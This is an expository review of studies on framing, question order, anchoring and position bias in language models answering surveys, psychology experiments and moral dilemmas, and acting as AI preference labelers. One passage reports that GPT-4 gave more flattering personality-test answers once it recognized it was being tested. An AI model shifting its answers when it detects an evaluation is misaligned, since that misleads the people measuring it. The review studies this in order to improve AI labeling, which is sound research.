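| Llama 2 size | "Wouldn't you agree," base | "Wouldn't you agree," chat | "Forbid," base | "Forbid," chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
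| 7B | +2 | +1 | −60 | −7 |
| 13B | −12 | +2 | −55 | −7 |
| 70B | +7 | +11 | −42 | +4 |

The conclusion about wording depends heavily on "forbid." With "Wouldn't you agree," the largest chat model moved further than its base version. The big reversals in the base models on the "forbid" questions could also come from a tendency to choose option A or to answer "yes." In the published examples, "yes" is always option A, and the measure subtracts the share of A answers to the "forbid" question from the share of B answers to the "allow" question. A model that always answered A would therefore score −100 regardless of the questions' content.

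The finding about typos has broader support. In 27 comparisons where typos significantly affected both versions of a model, the effect was larger in the chat model 21 times, and 68% larger on average. Still, all of this evidence comes from three pairs of models in one family.

The order results are harder to use. The printed formula subtracts the share choosing option A in the original version from the share choosing option D in the reversed version. If the letters refer to positions, a positive result means that an answer was chosen more often when it came last, which is the opposite of what people do with written lists. If they refer to the answers' original letters, the formula compares two different answers. The formula doesn't measure a preference for the first option under either reading, although the researchers counted positive results as human-like.

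People with firm opinions shift less when the wording changes, which makes sense if wording matters most to people who construct their preferences as they answer. Tjuatja and colleagues also tested whether models shifted more when they were uncertain, measuring uncertainty by how evenly a model's answers were spread over the options. They found no consistent relationship, with correlations ranging from −0.74 to +0.47 depending on the model and the alteration. So even when a model's average shift resembled the human one, it didn't reliably occur on the questions where the model was uncertain, which is where we would expect it if the cause were similar.

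Models whose opinions resembled the public's did not necessarily share the public's biases. The two GPT-3.5 models matched Pew respondents' opinions about equally well but reacted very differently to the alterations. Conversely, *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) points out that a convenience sample of people, such as volunteers recruited online, can differ from the population and still give a similar estimate of an experiment's effect. Developers who choose an AI labeler because it agrees with human annotators on average would therefore have to test separately whether it shows the same framing effects as the annotators.

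### Option order in the World Values Survey

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested nine newer models, all trained to follow instructions, on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values. The models ranged from the very small Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of 11 altered forms, for 167,400 answers in total.

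Reversing the options produced the most consistent result. All nine models chose the original first option more often when it came last. The increase ranged from 5% to 2,027%, the latter for Llama 3.1 8B. These are relative increases, so they can be very large when a model rarely chose the option to begin with. For example, 203 additional choices would be an increase of 2,030% for a model that started with 10, but 51% for one that started with 400.

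A bias towards a particular label is unlikely to be the cause, because each answer kept its number when it moved, so "very important" was number 1 at either end of the list. But "don't know" also moved, from last place to first. Llama 3.1 8B said "don't know" or gave an unusable answer 19% of the time with the original order and 2% with the reversed order, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so 40% and 8% of the time. Some of the gain for the last option may therefore have come from answers that had previously gone to "don't know." That would fit a general bias towards the last option, but keeping "don't know" in one place would have given a cleaner test.

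People tend to favor early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. Rupprecht and colleagues had expected the models to favor early options, but found that they favored late ones, and compare this result to oral surveys. They did not ask people these 62 questions, so the comparison is with the survey literature in general. A later version of the study covers 18 models and, Kang reports, finds the same tendency in almost all of them.

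The other alterations had less uniform effects. All nine models' average answers were closer to the center when the scale included a neutral option, whether it was added to a four-point scale or already part of a five-point scale. Removing "don't know" had no consistent effect. When questions were paraphrased, Llama 3.3 70B gave exactly the same spread of answers as before on 66% of them, Gemini on 55% and Llama 3.2 1B on 2%. When letters were randomly replaced, the figures were 52%, 68% and 5%. The two large models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini, were about as sensitive to typos as to paraphrases.

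However, an exact match is a strict requirement, because a model that answers somewhat randomly will seldom give the same spread of 25 answers twice, even to the same prompt. The low figures for small models probably reflect this randomness as well as sensitivity to wording. As in the studies of human annotators, there is no baseline from repeating the unaltered question.

### What remains after shuffling the options

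Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs, to 43 models and averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. They kept the letters in alphabetical order, and recorded the probability that a model gave to each letter. One of their measures is the leaning towards the letter A:

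A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

Here P(A) is the average probability of choosing A over all orders, and k is the number of options. If a model puts 80% probability on option A regardless of its content, then when asked its sex it will answer "male" 80% of the time if "male" is listed first and 20% of the time if "female" is. Its A-bias is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Shuffling the options removes this bias from the average answer, leaving an even split between male and female.

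Real base models came close to this. After averaging, their answers were nearly uniform on every question, whereas the census answers vary a lot from question to question. Americans are split almost evenly by sex, for example, but most answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Models trained to follow instructions gave more varied answers, but these were generally no closer to the census. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

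The census questions ask about the respondent's own sex, health insurance and recent births, and a language model without an assigned identity has none of these. An even split is a reasonable response when there are no facts to report, and in that respect it resembles a non-attitude. A labeler comparing two responses has both in its prompt, so the census result doesn't show that AI labelers have nothing to report once the order effect is gone.

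The finding also weakens some earlier comparisons between models' opinions and people's. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues extended their analysis to Pew and other opinion surveys, and found that models appeared most similar to whichever groups gave the most evenly spread answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* had reported that base models resembled lower-income people, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. In the Pew surveys, those groups' answers are the closest to uniform among the income, political and religious groups. The ranking of groups in that paper stayed the same when the answer options were shuffled. This is expected if the resemblance comes from evenly spread answers, because shuffling a model's options doesn't change which people answer most evenly.

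Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models favored the option labeled A even when it was not listed first. Rupprecht and colleagues, who numbered the options, found that models favored the last one. Models evidently do not share one order effect across formats, so a result from one layout is a poor guide to another.

### Experiments with human data for the same questions

Comparing models with the survey literature does not show how people would have answered the exact questions the models received. Several recent studies have human data from the same experiment.

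*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used an experiment in which 843 Americans rated their support for affordable housing on a four-point scale, once for a project two miles from home and once for a project an eighth of a mile away. A random half answered about the nearby project first. Support fell by 0.285 points more among homeowners than among renters when the project was closer. The researchers gave eight open-weight models descriptions of people with the same range of party affiliations and housing situations. Qwen 2.5 14B produced a difference of 0.242 points, the only result close enough to meet their standard for equivalence.

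Question order undermines that match. In Qwen's answers, the difference between owners and renters was 0.367 points higher when the nearby project came first. If the two orders carry equal weight, the −0.242 is an average of roughly −0.06 in one order and −0.43 in the other, neither very close to the human figure. For people, the order changed the difference by only 0.036, not distinguishable from zero. Cai and colleagues did not directly test whether the model was more sensitive to order than people were, but the gap is large. Qwen's answers also varied far less than people's, with about a tenth of the human variance in a typical group defined by party and housing.

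*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found a similar contrast in probability judgments. Two models estimated how likely something was before and after receiving a piece of evidence, and how likely the evidence would be under each possibility. Asking for the likelihood of the evidence first instead of last changed both models' estimates substantially. In human data from 2019, the median estimates were identical in the two orders, although one of the three comparisons was close to statistically significant.

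The effect of question order varies by model. In *CAPE* (2025), reordering the questions in a personality test barely changed the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which matches earlier findings for people, but significantly changed those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Braun found that rewording questions into a yes/no format significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish. He advises against using language models to simulate people's survey responses.

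The results look better in factorial surveys, where researchers ask people to rate short descriptions with several randomly varied features, then work out how much each feature matters. In *AI as Respondent*, Peng, Aassve and Cavalli (2026) used five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, to repeat two such surveys about what makes an ideal family. The original surveys had 5,186 respondents in China and 5,906 in the United States. Like people, the models gave higher ratings to families with better communication, more respect in the community and higher incomes, and the features mattered in broadly the same order. But the models' ratings varied less, with a variance of 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people. The models also gave more weight to harmony and respect than people did, and did not reproduce the differences between men's and women's ratings.

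Two other studies had similar results. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) turned each person's record from an experiment on perceived accuracy into a prompt. The models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not consistently reproduce their size. *Beyond Averages* (2026) repeated a 2010 consumer experiment that was not public and so was unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models reproduced the differences between conditions reasonably well but the spread of answers poorly.

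These successes mostly show models matching people's responses to relevant information, rather than to framing or order. Better communication is a good reason to rate a family higher, so even a respondent unaffected by framing or order should respond to it. A model can therefore match people in a factorial survey because it weighs the same considerations, yet react quite differently when a list is reversed. An AI preference labeler like this would broadly agree with human annotators about what makes a response good but have different biases.

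A language model can also be asked to predict an experiment's results instead of taking part in it. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, describes a 2026 study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which GPT-4 estimated how people would respond in 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Its estimates correlated strongly with the real results. However, a model could accurately predict how much the word "welfare" lowers people's support for spending even if the word didn't change its own answers.

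### Differences between answering a survey and labeling responses

An opinion question usually gives the respondent no material to examine. A labeling prompt contains two responses and often a list of criteria, so a model has much more to base its answer on, and wording and order might matter less. But two long, similar responses might be hard to tell apart, which leaves more room for position bias. Survey experiments can't settle this, but researchers have tested position bias between responses directly.

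AI labelers often write out their reasoning before they answer. Cai and colleagues asked three models for a short explanation before some of their answers, and these answers differed from direct ones in 21% to 35% of comparisons. Tjuatja and colleagues had tried something similar and saw little change in the models' behavior. Results from single-letter answers may or may not carry over to labelers that reason first.

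Even when a model shifts in the same direction as people, the cause may be different. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a standard personality test in 2023. When GPT-4 received 20 questions at once instead of one at a time, its answers became more flattering by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the material as a personality test from five questions with over 90% accuracy. Telling GPT-4 what the test was had about the same effect as asking five questions together. People give flattering answers too, presumably because they care how they look. A model may do it because developers trained it to present an agreeable character, or because flattering answers are common in text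 about such tests.

Models' training data may also include descriptions of the original experiments. Researchers can check for this by writing new material that follows the same design. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) tested 115 people and four models on both published and newly written scenarios about breaking rules. The survey experiments on framing and order rarely include such a check, although Salecha and colleagues found similar bias with paraphrased questions.

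A more demanding test is whether a model reproduces finer patterns in human order effects. In the Gallup poll about Clinton and Gore, question order moved the individual ratings by up to eight points but barely changed the share of people who gave different answers about the two politicians, which was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. Kang explains that this near-equality holds across 72 sets of human data. If a model's order effects had the same property, that would be better evidence of resemblance than a shift in the right direction. It still would not prove a shared cause, because a respondent who repeats their first answer a fixed fraction of the time, and otherwise answers the second question independently, would satisfy the equality exactly.

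Kang tried the test on a small Qwen model by measuring the probabilities of its answers. In 17 of 18 pairs of questions, the model put nearly all its probability on one answer, which left almost no disagreement to compare with the human pattern. Swapping the labels on the options also changed several of the results.

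## Classic framing and anchoring experiments repeated on language models

The classic framing and anchoring experiments compare answers that ought to agree, so a researcher can spot an unreasonable answer, which most opinion questions don't allow. But these experiments are famous, so a model's training data may include the expected results many times.

### Digital twins of 2,058 people

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, which took each person almost two and a half hours on average. The first three waves covered personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and included 16 classic experiments on judgment and choice. The fourth wave repeated the experiments, with each person in the same condition. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small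 OpenAI model, each person's other answers and asked it to respond to the experiments as that person would.

| Experiment | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Same options worded as gains or as losses | Liked the risky option more when the wording was about losses | Same direction |
| Height of the tallest redwood, after a high or low number | Estimates moved towards the number | Same direction |
| Number of African countries in the UN, after a high or low number | Estimates moved towards the number | No effect |
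| Purchases with or without money already spent (sunk cost) | Bought more after spending | Bought less after spending |
| Vaccine with a 5% risk of death, against a flu with a 10% risk | About 45% refused | 4% refused |

On the UN question, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, 54. This is a failure of role-play, because each twin was supposed to answer like a particular American, and the Americans were unsure enough that the anchor shifted their answers. Toubia and colleagues suggest that the twins cannot "unlearn" certain facts. But stored knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the twins did follow the anchor when asked for the height of the tallest known redwood, which is also public knowledge (about 380 feet). Perhaps the model recalls that figure less reliably.

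In the 11 experiments that compared separate groups, the human sample reproduced ten of the published results. The twins reproduced six of those ten in full, plus the redwood half of the anchoring result. They also matched the human results in two of the five experiments in which everyone saw all the conditions.

The headline accuracy figure makes the twins look better than this. For a question with a numerical scale, accuracy is 1 minus the error divided by the length of the scale, so a twin that answers 4 on a six-point scale when the person answered 5 is 80% accurate. The twins averaged 71.7%, while people repeating the same tasks matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. The researchers report the ratio of the two, about 88%. But random guessing scores 59.2% on this measure. The twins beat it by 12.5 percentage points, only 56% of the 22.5-point margin for people repeating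 the tasks.

### How twins can match a group but not its members

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins from the same data with six other models. Accuracy varied little, from 67.8% to 72.0%, but Gemma 4 31B reproduced only 5 of the 16 effects, while DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. The twins built with the three DeepSeek models showed no framing effect and were equally cautious with both wordings. Anchors made almost no difference on the UN question. Qwen 2.5 Max answered 54 in 99.95% of cases, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 93%. The sunk cost effect reversed in every model except DeepSeek V4-Flash.

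The twins were much worse at predicting individual people's answers. Most correlations between a person's answer to an item and their twin's answer were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks the twins did no better than random answers. The twins also tended to answer too high for people who gave low scores and too low for people who gave high ones.

A group effect can appear without any of this individual detail. In a hypothetical example, ten people rate their preference for a risky program from 1 to 6, and five read each wording.

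| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Twins' answers | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Average, people and twins | 3 | 4 |

The twins reproduce the one-point framing effect exactly and are 76% accurate by the measure above, although their answers depend only on which wording the person read. If a researcher pools the two groups, the twins' answers correlate with the people's at 0.33, entirely because of the wording. Correlations below 0.30 might therefore come from twins whose answers depend on the question but very little on the person. The correlations must also be low partly because nobody can predict the random variation in people's answers from one wave to the next.

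These data also don't show which individuals are susceptible to framing, because each person read the same wording in both waves and never answered the other version. This may not matter to a developer who only wants the average annotator's label. It does matter to a developer training a reward model to represent a particular user, because that user's twin could shift with the wording as the average person does, even if the user doesn't shift at all.

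### Naming the experiment in the prompt

A model may reproduce a famous result because it responds to the question as people do, or because it recognizes the experiment and gives the expected answer. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these possibilities with PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models. Each experiment has four main versions. The prompt either names the experiment or presents the task as routine, and the material is either the textbook scenario or an invented one with the same structure. In the framing experiment, the invented scenario replaces the disease outbreak with a logistics failure.

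Bose ran the framing experiment on gpt-oss-120B, with about 160 answers for each combination of conditions. The figures below are the share of answers choosing the sure option with the gain wording minus the share with the loss wording. For people, this difference is about 0.50.

| | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook scenario | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Invented scenario | 0.02 | 0.79 |

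When the prompt didn't name the framing effect, the model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings. When the prompt named it, the model chose the sure option in the textbook scenario 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses. The unnamed condition is closer to ordinary labeling and is a fairer comparison with people, who don't normally know they are in a framing experiment. On this evidence, gpt-oss-120B shows no framing effect on these problems unless the prompt mentions the effect, in which case it can show a larger one than people do.

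The near-zero figures don't rule out a weak framing effect, because a model that almost always picks the sure option has little room to shift. Toubia and colleagues avoided this problem by using a six-point scale, on which a respondent can lean further towards an option without switching. In one of Bose's other conditions, the prompt described the model as skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others, and the model chose the sure option only about half the time. That left plenty of room to shift, but the framing effect was still only 0.04 with the textbook scenario and −0.14 with the invented one. However, the description itself may have altered the framing effect, since adding it to a prompt that also named the experiment reversed the effect, to −0.32 and −0.46.

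The textbook scenario produced the smaller effect, which counts against the simplest explanation of why naming the experiment matters so much, that the model repeats the published percentages. If it did, the textbook scenario should produce the larger effect. Bose's results for another experiment look much more like recall. In Solomon Asch's study of conformity, people heard others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before giving their own. Bose named this experiment in a prompt to Llama 3.3 70B and described the model as valuing group harmony. The model gave the same wrong answer as the group 46% of the time when the task was about lines, but only 4% when it was about matching strings of symbols.

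A better explanation of the framing result is that the model has learned the expected outcome of a framing experiment and reproduces it in any scenario. A model trained to be helpful might also treat the experiment's name as a request to answer like a typical participant. The word "framing" could also shift the answers even if the model had learned nothing about the experiment. Bose hasn't yet run the most useful test, which is to give the wrong name. If a prompt called a framing problem an anchoring study and the framing effect disappeared, the model would have been following the label.

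An attempt to remove biases gives some support to the idea that models act out human biases. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a summary of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people treat gains, losses and probabilities. They also instructed the models to think like rational investors and avoid the mistakes the theory describes. On the three questions tested, rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points and human-like answers rose by about 20. The researchers attribute this to too much information. But the summary also described exactly how people answer such questions, which may have influenced the models more than the instruction to avoid those mistakes. A developer who warns an AI labeler about framing effects in its prompt should therefore check that the warning doesn't make them worse.

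Bose acknowledges that the framing result comes from one model, with one textbook scenario and one invented one. The difference between 0.62 and 0.79 is too large to be sampling error, but it may only reflect something about the logistics scenario. The size of an effect in the same model can depend on the material. Bose found no sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B under any condition, while Zhang and Ma's twins built on that model showed a reversed one. Bose's version practically gave the model the answer by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective.

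### Anchoring when the model has no stored answer

Anchoring in Bose's experiments depended heavily on the model's knowledge and little on the name. On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index for gpt-oss-120B was exactly 0 in every condition. On questions about invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning the model roughly repeated the anchor. Bose puts the human index at about 0.49.

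The second result may show extreme anchoring, or it may be a sensible response, since the one number mentioned in the question is the only information available about the price of a commodity that doesn't exist. Bose gives the two readings equal weight. Presenting the same number as the output of a random-number generator, as an experiment in the first section did, would help to decide between them.

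People usually answer anchoring questions with partial knowledge. They may not know how many African countries there are, but they know that it is more than five and fewer than 150, and the anchor influences their estimate within that range. Neither of Bose's two sets of questions covers such partial knowledge. Scoring a chatbot's response does involve it, since a labeler has the response but no stored score for it.

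*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* comes closer to the middle range by testing models on decisions with no right answer. In one example, the model plays a marketing manager who must decide what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. In the anchored version, the prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The study tested 20 models for 30 biases across 200 management scenarios and found every bias, including anchoring, in at least some models. The models reasoned freely before choosing, so anchoring is not confined to models that answer at once. The anchoring question might still carry information, though, because a manager who is asked about 87% may reasonably infer that a high figure is normal.

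An index of 0 can also hide a shift in the probabilities a model gives to its less likely answers. *Anchors in the Machine* therefore averages all 101 answers from 0% to 100%, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. Suppose a model gives the answer 28% a probability of 0.9 after either anchor, and the remaining 0.1 goes to 20% after a low anchor and to 40% after a high one. The weighted average is then 27.2% after the low anchor and 29.2% after the high one, although the most likely answer is 28% in both cases.

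The study ran this test on six small and mostly old models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, and found that most shifts were towards the anchor. Its overall results exclude the question about African countries, because the models might have memorized it, and use similar questions instead, such as what percentage of UN members are Asian or French-speaking. The results are weak evidence about current models, but the method could show whether an anchor shifts a model's probabilities even when its answers seem unaffected. This matters when developers use an AI labeler's probabilities as labels instead of its single most likely answer.

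### A framing effect in newer models

Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025), in *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, found a framing effect without naming the experiment, although Bose's result with the experiment unnamed might suggest that such effects vanish unless a prompt invites them. They gave six models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from a 1997 study of money illusion, the tendency to think about sums of money without allowing for inflation.

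In one problem, the respondent must agree now to sell computers in two years, either at a fixed price of $1,200 or at the market price at that time. Prices will probably rise by about 20%, but the exact figure is uncertain. The fixed price guarantees the dollar amount, while the market price keeps the real value of the profit steady. Each model answered every version ten times.

| Wording | Models choosing the fixed price | People choosing the fixed price |
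|---|---|---|
| In terms of real value | 0% | 19% |
| Neutral | 28% | 46% |
| In terms of dollars | 40% | 41% |

Between the first and last wordings, the models' answers moved by 40 percentage points and people's by 22, in the same direction. The percentages pool all six models, so they could hide large differences between them. For example, some models might always have taken the fixed price under the last wording while others never did. The wordings also differ in content. The one about real value explains that a market price will leave real profit "essentially the same," and a model could simply be using that explanation.

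Elsewhere, the models were less prone to money illusion than people. When asked which employee was better off in economic terms, one with a 2% raise and no inflation or one with a 5% raise and 4% inflation, the models picked the first 98% of the time, compared with 71% for people. When asked which employee was happier, they split almost evenly. Ciganovic and colleagues conclude that the models resemble people more on subjective questions than on objective ones. They also report that some responses identified the problem as money illusion, and a few mentioned the 1997 study. Models can therefore recognize the experiment even when the prompt doesn't name it.

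### Yes-no questions about moral choices

Moral dilemmas give a labeler even less to check an answer against. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, asked models what people should do, or would do, in such dilemmas. 404 Media lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, and illustrates the result with a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. One version of the question is whether you leave the call to help and the other is whether you stay on it rather than help, so a model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself.

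Answers can reflect omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing, or a bias towards "no", which is a preference for the word or for rejecting whatever the question proposes. Asking both whether to leave and whether to stay separates the two. If a model says "no" to leaving the meeting 90% of the time and "no" to staying 70% of the time, it stays 90% of the time with the first wording and 30% with the second. The wording effect is the 60-point difference, and the average of 60% in favor of staying is the better measure of the model's preference for inaction.

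Cheung and colleagues compared the models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, and the models favored inaction more than people did. A second study, with 474 people, found the same. It also found that most models, unlike people, tended to answer "no", so their advice reversed when the question was reworded. The models showed both biases again in a third study, which used 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. According to PsyPost, people showed neither bias on the everyday dilemmas. "Amplify" therefore fits only the bias towards inaction, because people did not share the bias towards "no". An AI labeler that leaned towards "no" would add an effect that human annotators don't have.

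Omission bias was stronger in models than in people in one set of problems, but much weaker in *Twin-2K-500*, where almost all the digital twins accepted the risky vaccine. Toubia and colleagues raise the possibility that the models trust doctors more than people do. Another possible reason is that much public health advice recommends vaccination, whereas chatbots are trained to be cautious about recommending other actions that might hurt someone. A single omission bias score for a model would hide this difference by averaging the two results.

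Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers to moral questions. They argue that earlier conclusions about how closely models agree with people on such questions do not hold, because the way the options were presented had distorted the results.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten more recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. When an ordinary yes-no question lists "Yes" before "No," a model that picks "No" might be rejecting the proposal, favoring the word or favoring the last position. Huang separated these explanations by asking both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", reversing the printed order and changing the answer labels.

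The largest apparent yes-no biases were almost entirely preferences for particular words and positions. By contrast, Huang found a hidden bias of up to 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict in several of the newest models, even though their answers hardly changed when the question was flipped, which would normally suggest no bias. This could happen if a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes cancels out a preference for the word "no." Shuffling the options would not reveal the tendency to agree, because it follows the verdict wherever it appears. Asking models to reason first changed the biases but did not remove them.

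Huang also had models state their decisions in ordinary prose, which a second model then converted into verdicts. Two scoring models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored. The verdicts had a median correlation of 0.87 with the tested models' answers on a graded scale. This suggests that a model's moral judgment can be fairly stable even when its yes-no answers are not, and that much of the instability comes from the answer format.

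### Preferences and beliefs across model generations

Ciganovic and colleagues' distinction between subjective and objective questions resembles a pattern that Bini and colleagues had found in older models. Bini and colleagues asked twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families each of 16 experimental questions 100 times. Six questions were about preferences and ten were about beliefs. They counted an answer about preferences as rational if it fit expected utility theory, in which a person weighs each final outcome by its probability, and an answer about beliefs as rational if it followed the rules of probability. They counted any other answer as human-like if it matched what most people do.

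One of the preference questions closely resembles the disease problem. In the first version, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, even though the prompt contained both versions. Llama 3 70B took the certain option in both versions every time.

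Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to the six preference questions, but more rational answers to the ten belief questions. Claude 2 gave human-like answers on one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku on three and the larger Claude 3 Opus on four. On the belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro mostly gave rational answers on two, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. One of the ten was an anchoring question from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper. Stored knowledge could explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted the anchor as easily as better reasoning could.

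The trend in preferences needs some caution. The four main models gave the same kind of answer to most questions nearly every time, so 100 repetitions add little information, and the result depends mainly on six questions and twelve models. The rise in human-like answers with size was the only comparison for preference questions that was not statistically significant. The test for size also treats GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published the size of either. The scoring for the problem above counts choosing the certain option in both versions as rational but choosing the gamble in both as neither rational nor human-like, even though someone who always gambles is just as consistent and simply prefers risk.

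Later models don't clearly continue the trend. In Zhang and Ma's comparison, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced more human effects than the older DeepSeek models, but it did not reproduce the framing effect. Bose's unnamed framing problem had almost no effect on gpt-oss-120B, though the contract problem did shift the answers of models from late 2025. Whether a model shows a framing effect seems to depend at least as much on the problem as on the model's generation.

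If the split between preferences and beliefs carried over to labeling, an AI labeler would tend to lose the human effects when judging matters of belief, such as whether a response gets a date right. It might keep them when judging something closer to a preference, such as whether a response is too blunt. Prompts could change the models' answers slightly. Telling models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by 4.3 points, and telling them to think like a real-world retail investor lowered it by 3.9.

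### Pretraining and fine-tuning as sources

A model could pick up framing effects from human writing during pretraining, when it learns to predict text. It could also pick them up from human annotators during fine-tuning, when developers turn it into an assistant, and the effects could then carry over from each generation of labels to the next.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF partly explains why models' answers to preference questions became more human-like, but their data can't test this because all twelve models had been through some form of RLHF. Training text could also explain the change, since it includes prospect theory and newer and larger models learned from more text or learned more from it. RLHF could teach a framing effect only if the preference labels contained one, and researchers have hardly tested whether they do.

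Cheung and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing three versions of Llama 3.1: a model that had only been pretrained, a chatbot, and Centaur, which had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. All three share the same pretraining, so a bias that comes from it should not depend on the chatbot training. The researchers concluded that omission bias and the bias towards "no" probably arise when developers fine-tune models as chatbots. People don't show the bias towards "no", which fits this conclusion because a model is unlikely to have copied it from human answers. However, the comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't show which part of the fine-tuning is responsible. Human labels that reward caution could produce these biases, and so could written examples of refusals.

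Fine-tuning does not always make models more sensitive to wording. In Tjuatja and colleagues' survey experiments, the chat versions of Llama 2 mostly shifted less than the base versions when "allow" became "forbid," though the measure had problems of its own. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning weakens some tendencies from pretraining and adds new ones. To trace a particular effect, researchers could fine-tune two different pretrained models on each of two datasets. The effect would come from pretraining if it depends on which pretrained model is used, and from fine-tuning if it depends on which dataset is used. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is chance.

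## Experiments on AI labelers at work: order, wording and anchors

The survey and puzzle experiments did not show how much order, wording and irrelevant numbers affect a model when it judges complete responses. Researchers have tested all three in labeling tasks, but order far more often than the others.

### Position bias and asking in both orders

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had to deal with position bias in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, an early comparison of training on AI labels with training on human labels. Their labelers were three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model. Each labeler read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, wrote out its reasoning and answered 1 or 2. The researchers then swapped the summaries and asked again. A labeler that judges only the content should switch its answer.

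| PaLM 2 labeler | Chose the same position both times | Share of those cases in which it chose the first position |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 18% | 94% |
| Small | 21% | 9% |
| Extra-small | 56% | 1% |

The large labeler leaned towards the first summary and the other two towards the second. Harder comparisons might show more bias, because the researchers kept only pairs in which human annotators strongly preferred one summary.

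The usual remedy is to show the labeler each pair in both orders and average the results, as Lee and colleagues did. Their labels were probabilities, which are easy to average. When a labeler only names a winner, developers can treat contradictory answers as a tie or drop the pair.

Averaging stops position from favoring either response, but it can understate how much better one of them is. Adding a term for position to the Bradley-Terry formula shows why:

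P(A preferred when first) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + b)

P(A preferred when second) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) − b)

b is the labeler's lean towards the first position, and a negative b means a lean towards the second. Suppose A's advantage is 1.10, so the labeler would choose A 75% of the time without position bias, and b is 2.20. The labeler then chooses A 96% of the time when it comes first and 25% when it comes second. The average, 61%, correctly favors A, but a reward model trained on it would learn a gap of about 0.43 instead of 1.10.

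A developer can instead estimate b from the labels and remove it, which preserves the gap if b is about the same for every pair. *DIAL* (2026) does this by building on a 1970s extension of the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Position bias in recent models

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 labelers on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses that people have compared. It measured position bias as the difference between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the response shown first, with each pair judged in both orders. Scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 0.045. On the same measure, Lee and colleagues' labelers would score about 0.08, 0.09 and 0.27. Position bias therefore seems to have shrunk since 2023, though the tasks were different.

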